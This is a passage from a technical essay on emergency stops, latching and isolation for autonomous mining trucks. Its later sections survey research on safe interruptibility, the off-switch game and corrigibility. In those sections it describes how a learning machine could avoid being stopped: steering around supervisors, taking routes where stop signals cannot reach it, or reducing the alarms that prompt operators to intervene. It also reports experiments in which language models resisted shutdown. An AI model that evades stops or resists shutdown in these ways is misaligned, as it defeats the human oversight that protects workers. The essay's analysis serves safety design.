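The rule doesn't cover self-clearing stops, so both of the well-documented cases could have happened at a mine that followed it. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, Western Australia's 2015 code of practice already listed restarting a vehicle remotely from an inappropriate location as an example of what could go wrong.

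Extending the rule to every stop would have helped at Goonyella, because the truck would have waited for someone to release it. It might not have helped in the Report 286 case. The trucks there did wait for a person to deactivate the last vehicle, and a supplier could argue that this counted as operator intervention.

A useful rule would have to define an intervention. The action should apply to a particular truck, and the person taking it should know that it will let that truck move. It should also be separate from the command to drive, as ISO 13850 already requires for emergency stops. Deactivating a pickup would not count, whoever does it.

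### What would it cost to latch every stop?

The simplest remedy is to latch every stop, so that a stopped truck cannot move until a controller releases it. But autonomous trucks stop very often, and most of those stops are harmless.

Suppose a mine has 50 trucks, each truck makes four automatic stops in a 12-hour shift, and one in five stops lasts longer than ten seconds. A controller needs a minute to check and release a latched truck, and 2% of latched trucks fail to respond, so somebody has to go out to them. These invented figures illustrate how quickly the work grows.

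| Which automatic stops latch | Releases per shift | Controllers' time per shift | Visits to trucks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Those longer than 10 seconds | 40 | 40 minutes | About 580 |
| All | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 2,900 |

Latching everything would take about 14% of the shift for each of two controllers, who may already be overworked. It would also send people out to stopped trucks about eight times a day, and two operators in Report 286 were nearly injured doing that.

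These visits have other risks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain that in the 2018 recovery that ended in a collision on a ramp, the restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and the driver had no warning of the delay. An interlock that kept the truck still until it was broadcasting would probably have prevented the collision.

Latching only stops that last longer than ten seconds seems a better compromise. If people on foot must stay at least 50 m from a truck that nobody has isolated, they need about half a minute to reach it at a brisk walk, so anyone is unlikely to be beside the truck if it restarts within ten seconds. In both Report 286 and Goonyella, the trucks stood still long enough for people to climb out of their vehicles and walk, so a ten-second limit would very probably have latched those stops.

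Near an excavator, the limit for communication failures should be zero, because people may already be close to the truck when it stops. The truck also has to apply the latch itself, because a message from the control room won't reach it during the outage that makes the latch necessary.

A long outage could leave all 50 trucks latched at once. Two controllers would need 25 minutes to release them one by one, and would be tempted to use a "release all" button if they had one. Using it would recreate the danger at Goonyella on a larger scale. Releasing one loading area at a time, after its excavator operator confirms by radio that everyone is clear, would be slower but much safer.

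### How people and software get around interlocks

Delay costs money, which gives people a reason to look for shortcuts. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous mobile mining plant* warns that delays in reaching a machine after an incident may increase the financial loss. A controller with ten latched trucks and a waiting excavator will feel this pressure much more directly than the engineer who designed the latch.

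Limiting who can override a control only partly solves the problem. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests in its code that mines restrict specific functions to authorised personnel, but the staff who deactivated the vehicles in Report 286 may well have been authorised to do so. They did not correctly understand what was holding the trucks.

Some interlocks have failed without anyone trying to defeat them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that a software error let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a truck's load at a closed crusher. Mines put considerable effort into testing software updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. A mine should repeat its restart tests after every update, because the new version may break an interlock that worked before.

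Other interlocks depend on someone remembering to switch them on. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the system kept driverless trucks out of closed working areas only if people in light vehicles had locked those areas electronically. When they forgot, or didn't press the button properly, trucks drove in. It would be safer for an area to stay locked until someone deliberately opens it, although forgetting to open it would then hold up production.

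An interlock can also protect the wrong place. In May 2018, an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working with a manned drill, because somebody had set the wrong electronic boundary. Workers saw the rig and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 m from the manned drill. A gate interlock can confirm that the gate is shut, but not that everybody has left the zone behind it. In some underground mines, people have activated automated equipment in a closed-off zone while others were still at a different working face there.

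In 1989, a reference model for mining automation sponsored by the US Bureau of Mines proposed a safety system that could limit the harm from such mistakes. The system would have its own sensors and its own picture of the surroundings. It and the main controller would regularly test each other, and some protective functions would keep working even when an operator took complete control. Under this design, deactivating a vehicle in the fleet software would not have been enough to let the two trucks in Report 286 proceed, provided the safety system could still detect the people beside them.

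### What regulators have reported since

Regulators' notices from 2025 and 2026 seem to contain no new restart case as well documented as Report 286. Western Australia's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) from WorkSafe Mines Safety, a special edition on traffic, highlights four incidents, none involving a machine described as autonomous. Four selected incidents are very weak evidence that restart failures have stopped.

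NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) is a May 2025 fact sheet on collisions involving machines in autonomous operation. It lists five critical controls that the New South Wales regulator's inspectors will assess. One is effective isolation, including releasing stored energy and checking that both steps have worked. The regulator therefore treats isolation as a way to prevent collisions as well as a maintenance procedure.

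Accidents with ordinary remote controls are also relevant, because a crew may use a handheld control to recover a cabless truck. WorkSafe WA's *Risks associated with the use of remote controls to move skip bins* (2026) describes a July 2024 accident in Western Australia in which a worker stepped between a skip bin and the back of the truck loading it while the remote control was still active. The control was triggered accidentally, and the bin swung and crushed the worker. Before approaching a machine, workers should make sure that no handset, including their own, can move it.

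WorkSafe New Zealand describes a screening machine at a quarry that turned on its tracks and hit another machine. The operator assumed he had pressed the remote by accident, so the crew moved the machine and carried on. The workers suspected a fault and isolated the machine only after it turned by itself again while a different operator had the remote. An unexpected movement should be reason enough to isolate a machine the first time, even when someone offers an innocent explanation.

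People also get confused about the mode of equipment other than haul trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed almost 92,000 US mine incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that mentioned automation. None involved automated mining equipment, but in most of them somebody had switched modes by accident or didn't know which mode was on. The equipment included conveyors and automatic doors. According to Safe to Work, Queensland's regulator has recommended that mines consider mode lights for shuttle cars, which carry coal in underground mines.

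### Approaching a truck that has no cab

In Report 286, one operator escaped danger by getting into the cab and taking control. That is impossible with a cabless truck, so if one starts to move, a person beside it can only get out of the way or try to hit a stop button on the frame as it passes.

It may also be harder to get clear of a two-way truck such as the AT150, because it can set off in either direction and someone standing at either end could be in its path. The horn signal should therefore indicate which way the truck is about to go, and the truck should wait several seconds after sounding it before moving off.

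Before anyone works on the truck, they need to isolate it, which means physically separating it from the energy that could move it. A battery switch alone is not enough, as the MT4400 truck that rolled towards its driver showed. A good isolation point should:

- apply a mechanical parking brake before it cuts the power
- disconnect the drive, so that neither the software nor a remote operator can turn the wheels
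- release stored energy, such as hydraulic pressure and the charge in high-voltage electronics, without releasing the parking brake
- accept a personal padlock from each member of the crew
- let the crew check the result, for example by asking the control room to try to start the truck

People should be able to reach the isolation point from the ground at both ends or on both sides of the truck, so that nobody has to walk around a live truck to find it. They still have to stand next to the truck to isolate it, so something else has to keep it stopped while they approach.

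ISO's approach mode is meant to keep the truck still until someone intervenes at the machine. The controller should be able to put the truck into this mode remotely but not take it out. If the network is down, the crew needs another way to trigger the mode, such as a portable stop device with its own radio link. In Report 286, a device that latched the trucks would have held them even after the last bubble disappeared.

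The crew must also be able to see from a safe distance that approach mode is on. A lamp that shows only "manual" or "autonomous" is a poor guide on a cabless truck, which is rarely in manual mode. It would be more useful for the lamp to show what could make the truck move:

| State of the truck | What could make it move | May people approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in autonomous mode | A new instruction or a gap in traffic | No |
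| Exception mode | The cause of the stop disappearing | No |
| Approach mode | Somebody using a control on the truck | Yes, to reach the isolation point |
| Isolated and locked | Nothing, until the crew removes its locks | Yes, to work on it |
| Lamp off | Unknown | No |

The lamp should respond to the actual position of the brake and the latch, not just to the controller's command. Otherwise it could signal that the truck is safe when the parking brake has failed to engage. A dark lamp has to mean "stay away", because a dead bulb and a truck without power look the same from 50 m. If the lamp has failed, the crew needs to confirm the truck's state another way, for example with a portable device that receives an acknowledgement directly from the truck.

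Mines should use approach mode only when a person intends to go to the truck, not for routine stops, because somebody has to walk to the truck to end it. A stop caused by a long network outage can instead latch in a way that lets the controller release it remotely.

Removing the last padlock must not start the truck or send it back to the task it had before the stop. The crew should switch off approach mode at the machine, move to an agreed place and report by radio that everyone is there. The controller should give the truck a new task only after receiving that report.

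## Would these stops still work on a machine that learns and plans?

The stops described so far assume that the software driving the machine doesn't anticipate a stop, can't alter the path that the stop command takes to the brakes, and gains nothing by avoiding a stop. A truck that follows fixed rules can hardly break these assumptions, but a machine that learns from experience or plans ahead might. Designers of such a machine therefore have to consider interruptibility, which means that people can halt the machine and that it neither resists a halt nor learns to avoid one.

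| Assumption | Driverless trucks today | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| No anticipation | The stop command arrives without warning | Software that predicts stops from past trips |
| No control over the command's path | Separate equipment carries the command to the brakes | Software that can choose a route without radio coverage, or that relays the command itself |
| Nothing to gain | The truck carries out its assignment and earns no score | Training that rewards tonnes delivered or penalises stops |

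Manufacturers publish little about their driving software, so the middle column is partly inferred. Planning is already routine, as the AT150 shows, but the published descriptions don't suggest that any truck's planning takes into account who might press a stop button.

Dispatch software may come closest to an exception. If it estimates journey times from recent trips, a ramp where people often stop trucks will look slow, and the software will send fewer trucks there. This could be useful, because it keeps trucks away from people, but it would happen without anyone having decided that it should.

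### Excavators that learn to dig

Learned control has reached excavators sooner than haul trucks, at least in published research. Two common methods are reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numerical rewards, and imitation learning, in which it copies an expert. Both produce a policy, a rule for choosing the next action.

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, combined both methods on a scaled-down hydraulic excavator. Reinforcement learning controlled the approach to the pile and the movement of the loaded bucket, imitation learning controlled the digging, and fixed code emptied the bucket. The learned digging policy lifted an average of 6.52 kg per cycle, compared with 2.68 kg for a fixed digging motion.

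Designers can give a policy more or less freedom. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), the policy for a Hitachi ZX120 excavator chooses only four numbers, which a fixed program turns into a bucket path. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), the policy directly sets the speed of each joint. It trained in simulation with its commands delayed by up to 1.2 seconds so that it would learn to compensate. A policy can evidently adapt to regular features of the machine it controls, and it could also adapt to frequent stops if they occur during training.

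A stop that cuts hydraulic power should halt any of these excavators, whatever the policy commands. It is harder to say how a policy's learning is affected when people repeatedly stop the machine.

### How stops can teach a truck to avoid a ramp

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, gives the example of a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and staff then shut it down and carry it in. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

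The same thing could happen to a truck. Suppose it earns 10 points for a trip up the north ramp and 7 for a longer trip by the south road. Surveyors work beside the north ramp and stop the truck on 40% of its trips there, and a stopped trip earns nothing. The north ramp now averages 6 points a trip, so the truck learns to take the south road. It can learn this from its scores alone, without any concept of a surveyor or a button.

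Whether the truck learns this lesson depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, share the same basic rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next step − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the truck learns, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. Q-learning values the next step using the best action available at that point, whether or not the truck took it, while Sarsa uses the action the truck took.

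When the truck reaches the surveyors, it can drive on, which is worth 10, or halt, which is worth 0. Pressing the stop button forces it to halt. The table omits γ for simplicity.

| Method | How it values reaching the surveyors | Value of the north ramp | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action there, driving on | 10 | North |
| Sarsa | The average of what the truck did, 60% driving on and 40% halting | 6 | South |
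| Safe-Sarsa | The action its own policy would have taken without the stop | About 10 | North |

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system "safely interruptible" if it ends up choosing its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning can be safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their small modification of Sarsa, called Safe-Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the calculation.

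The result depends on how the truck records a stop. In that framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the truck's policy, so the log should record the truck's action as halting. If the log instead records the action as driving on, followed by the truck standing still, Q-learning will also value driving on at only 6. This matters for a hardware stop that acts directly on the brakes, because the driving software may still be commanding the truck to move. The stop circuit should therefore report each stop to the learning system, but it must not depend on that system to work.

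### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning holds only under several conditions:

- The truck faces a finite number of situations and can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards have upper and lower limits.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, but not so fast that learning stalls.
- The truck keeps trying every action in every situation, while its ordinary choices settle on the best one it has found.

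The last condition conflicts with a reliable stop, because a truck that people always halt at a certain bend never learns what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the system ignore some interruptions early in training, with a probability that falls towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a system that has visited a situation n times could ignore a stop there with a probability of 1/√n. It would ignore one stop in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. It would take about 52,000 visits to match the failure probability of 0.0044 calculated earlier for a stop tested once a year.

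No mine could accept an emergency stop that works this way. But the truck could do this part of its learning in simulation, where ignoring a stop harms nobody. At a real mine, people would stop the truck on only some trips, and it could get the experience it needs from the others. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well a real robot learned. Letting the robot explore by itself within safety limits often worked better than frequent guidance.

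Real machines also don't meet the condition that the number of situations be finite, because camera images and positions vary continuously. The obstacle-removal excavator uses a variant of Q-learning, but the proof doesn't automatically apply to it. The boulder excavator uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes such methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes fix them. This would matter only if the machine kept training while people were stopping it.

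*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several systems that learn at once and warns that interruptions may change the joint policy that a central server learns. In a fleet, for example, if people often stop one truck at a junction, the trucks queueing behind it could learn to avoid the junction even though nobody has stopped them.

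Safe interruptibility also has a drawback that matters on a ramp. A truck that behaves as if nobody will ever stop it has no incentive to stay slow enough to stop, so on a steep downgrade it could learn to drive faster than its retarder can control. Fixed speed limits, enforced outside the learned policy, would still be necessary. Orseau and Armstrong raise the related problem of scheduled interruptions, which the system should prepare for, and suggest that these may need a completely different solution.

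### Training a robot to avoid stops

Some robotics researchers teach robots to avoid interventions, because each one is a sign that the robot was doing something wrong. *MILE* (2025) describes earlier methods that add a penalty for interventions or give a negative reward for each one. *Res-HIL* (2026) also penalises the steps just before a person takes over, with the largest penalty for the last step. It limits how many interventions it penalises in a training run, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

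Training a robot to avoid interventions can work well when people intervene at every mistake, but an emergency stop carries much less information, because it shows only that something was wrong and not what the robot should do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested learning from stops with a simulated lander and a supervisor that stopped the lander if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy that learned only to avoid stops avoided the ground altogether, so it never landed.

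The equivalent for a haul truck would be to stay parked. Pronovost and colleagues reduced the problem by starting from a policy that already did the task fairly well and penalising departures from it. Their method improved performance more consistently across kinds of supervision, particularly when stops were rare or uninformative.

Their solution makes the robot more useful but doesn't fully solve the safety problem. A robot can be stopped less often because it drives more carefully or because it stays away from people who have stop buttons, and a count of stops doesn't show which. A mine that wants its trucks to learn from mistakes should therefore have someone review each stop and label what went wrong, rather than treat every press of the button as a penalty.

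### When would a machine let a person decide?

A machine that plans could also consider whether to allow a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a choice between three options. The machine can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to object, or propose the action and let the person decide. It tries to maximise the value to the person, but it doesn't know for certain what that value is.

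Suppose a truck has stopped for an object on the road. Driving on is worth +10 with probability 0.8, because the object is probably dust, and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the truck defers to a person who judges perfectly, that person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The extra 4 points come entirely from the mistakes the person prevents.

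Now suppose the judge errs with probability e, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

| Chance that the judge errs | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | Defer |
| 10% | 6.8 | Defer |
| 20% | 5.6 | Defer |
| 33.3% | 4 | No difference |
| 50% | 2 | Act without asking |

Deferring is better only when e is below one third. The threshold also depends on how confident the machine is. If it puts the chance that driving on is good at 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the judge is wrong less than 2% of the time. An overconfident truck would have a reason to bypass a competent controller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

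If driving on could kill somebody, and we replace −20 with −1,000, acting without asking is worth −192, which is worse than switching off. Deferring is worth 8 − 208e, which is better than switching off only if e is below about 4%. If the judge is less reliable than that, the best choice is to stay stopped.

It is hard to say how often real supervisors err. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training, and 30.1 to 48.2% of their corrections were no better than the robot's own action. That range is mostly above one third, but the comparison is loose because choosing a robot's next movement is harder than deciding whether to stop a truck. The figures also leave out the times when people correctly did nothing.

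*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. More seriously, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the model assumes the machine is already trying to serve the person's interests, and designing such a machine is an unsolved problem. A truck rewarded only for tonnes delivered, for example, has no reason to treat a stop as useful advice.

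Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the person is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn some other way whether to go ahead, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide. They also show that making a machine more uncertain than it should be makes it less useful, so designers can't simply add uncertainty until it always defers to the person.

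For emergency stops, the game is best read as a warning against letting the machine choose whether to defer. An emergency stop has to override every other function, and people need to know that the button works even when the software calculates that they are very likely wrong.

### Why rewarding obedience is difficult

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. They see no difficulty in making a simple machine stop when someone presses a button, but a problem arises when a machine can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or persuading people not to press it.

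One remedy is to reward the machine for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose uninterrupted work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. By giving up one point of work, the machine can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
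| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

The machine gains by preventing the press if the reward is too small, and by causing one if the reward is too large. A truck might cause a press by driving dangerously near a surveyor. The machine leaves the button alone only when the two outcomes are worth nearly the same to it, which in this example means a reward between about 7.75 and 10.25. That range narrows as the button becomes easier for the machine to influence.

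"Utility indifference" is meant to keep being shut down and continuing to work equal in value to the machine as circumstances change, but Soares and colleagues found two faults in it. The first appears in their example of a machine that writes new software to control a construction site's heavy machinery. Because the machine is indifferent to shutdown, it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the heavy machinery obey a stop command. The second fault is that the machine plans as if nobody will press the button. If a coin toss will decide whether it earns 10 points or nothing, its calculated score rises if it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses.

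They also ask what "shut down" should mean halfway through a construction job, since halting heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby. Mine operators face the same question whenever a truck is on a wet ramp, and they must answer it before any training reward can encourage the right behaviour.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every setting of a broad class, and proposes separate rewards, with safety always ranked above the task. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends machines whose goal is to be shut down, and argues that the danger of their manipulating people into pressing the button is not so serious. Shutdown would be a poor goal for a haul truck, because the truck could achieve it by alarming someone into stopping it.

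The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, a machine that expects to do better if nobody presses its stop button will try to prevent a press. Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. A machine that cares about people's wishes would take this into account, much as a dog drops food when its owner tells it to. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that people couldn't shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. The reply is weaker for a truck rewarded only for the tonnes it moves, because that truck isn't designed to care about people's wishes.

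Thorstad also argues that some remedies reduce performance too much. One method, based on Thornley's work, trains a machine to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a simple grid game, the machine chose at random between a short run and a longer one that would have earned more. A mine probably wouldn't accept a truck that ended its shift at random, though it might accept a smaller loss of output.

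It is also uncertain which of these models describes the machines people will build. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most will have settled goals rather than useful doubts about what their goals should be, but it accepts that training that rewards deference might produce reliably obedient machines. In experiments, some language models, including one that controlled a robot, have interfered with their own shutdown even when told to allow it (Schlatter et al., 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*; Palisade Research, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*).

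### A draft standard that excludes learning on the job

The committee draft of ISO 6135 covers earth-moving machines that cause harm while working as designed. For example, a truck's camera may have no fault but still fail to recognise a person in dust. The functional-safety standards discussed earlier deal mainly with faults, so the draft would fill a gap. Its French title refers to control systems with "non-deterministic" aspects, which suggests that the committee has learned software in mind.

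ISO 6135 excludes machines that use "self-evolving behaviour/online learning" outside the development phase. A truck that learns in simulation and then runs fixed software at the mine could therefore come under the standard, but one that keeps adjusting its policy on the haul road could not. The supplier of the second truck couldn't use ISO 6135 to show that it is safe, though the exclusion doesn't ban the truck. ISO's companion draft on human factors, ISO 25366, covers "indeterminate" control systems that designers have evaluated under ISO 6135, so it may not cover a truck that learns on site either.

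The exclusion is sensible, because a test result is weak evidence about a policy that has changed since the test. But many suppliers would probably prefer to collect data from the whole fleet, retrain the software at the office and send out a new fixed version. The public abstract doesn't make clear whether this retraining counts as development. It seems likely to, in which case a policy could learn to avoid stops from one version to the next, even though no truck learns at the mine. The final standard should require suppliers to explain how they handle stops in their training data.

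### Is an independent hardware stop enough?

Many engineers would consider most of this theory unnecessary for a haul truck, because a button that acts directly on the brakes stops the truck whatever its software has learned. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act, recommends several layers of protection, in which training shapes the policy, software checks each command before the robot carries it out, and an emergency stop remains independent of both.

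Incident records also support building the stop first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. For vehicles and robots where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means to stop them was usually missing, rather than the authority to do so. The incidents come from a public database and aren't a representative sample, but if a mine has no reliable stop, that is clearly a more urgent problem than the possibility that software might avoid one.

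The opposing view is that a stop works only if somebody uses it in time. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to destroy an AI with explosives at the first sign of trouble, and notes that the AI could still interfere with the detonator or the person. A haul truck is far less capable than that AI, but even a much simpler system could affect when people use the stop and whether the signal reaches the truck.

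Suppose a truck learns to minimise its journey time and can choose its own path. Surveyors stop it on 5% of its trips past them, and each stop delays it by ten minutes, which adds an average of 30 seconds per trip. Another path takes 20 seconds longer but runs behind a rock bank that blocks the signal from the surveyors' handsets. This path is 10 seconds faster on average, so the truck learns to use it. The surveyors' stop commands then can't reach the truck, even though its brakes, valve and receivers all work.

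With an active stop, such as the A-Stop handset, the truck gains from poor coverage because a stop command may not reach it. A heartbeat system halts the truck when the signal is lost, so the same learning process would steer it towards good coverage. This is another reason to prefer a heartbeat for machines that learn, despite the needless stops it causes.

Planning software could also affect whether the operator presses the stop button. The control-room operator relies largely on what the system displays, so software that learns to classify uncertain objects as dust would raise fewer alarms and give the operator fewer reasons to intervene. If the truck habitually takes wet ramps too fast, the operator may hesitate because a sudden stop could send it sliding. The software could develop such habits without any plan to deceive, if they earned it a better score in training.

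People may fail to press a button even without such influence. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee did. He died ten days later. The escalator's stop hardware was independent and easy to reach, and the danger was visible. A control-room operator whose display shows nothing wrong has much less evidence that a stop is needed.

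An independent hardware stop is therefore enough for a machine whose learned software has little freedom, such as an excavator policy that chooses four numbers for a bucket path. It is probably enough for today's haul trucks, if it acts on the brakes safely. It isn't enough for a machine that chooses its own routes and speeds and whose training penalizes stops, or for one that can't stop safely without its software, such as the balancing robots described earlier.

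Those machines need a stop backed by limits that the learned software can't change. A separate controller should enforce maximum speeds and keep the machine on roads with radio coverage. The control room should have at least one camera or position signal that doesn't pass through the driving software. These measures restrict what the machine can do instead of trying to get its goals right, so they don't require solving the theoretical problem of corrigibility.

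Mines should also check what each new software version has learned. If people press the stop button half as often after an update, but near misses recorded by other vehicles haven't fallen, the trucks may have learned to avoid being stopped rather than to avoid danger. Mapping the trucks' routes before and after the update against radio coverage would help to show whether they have.
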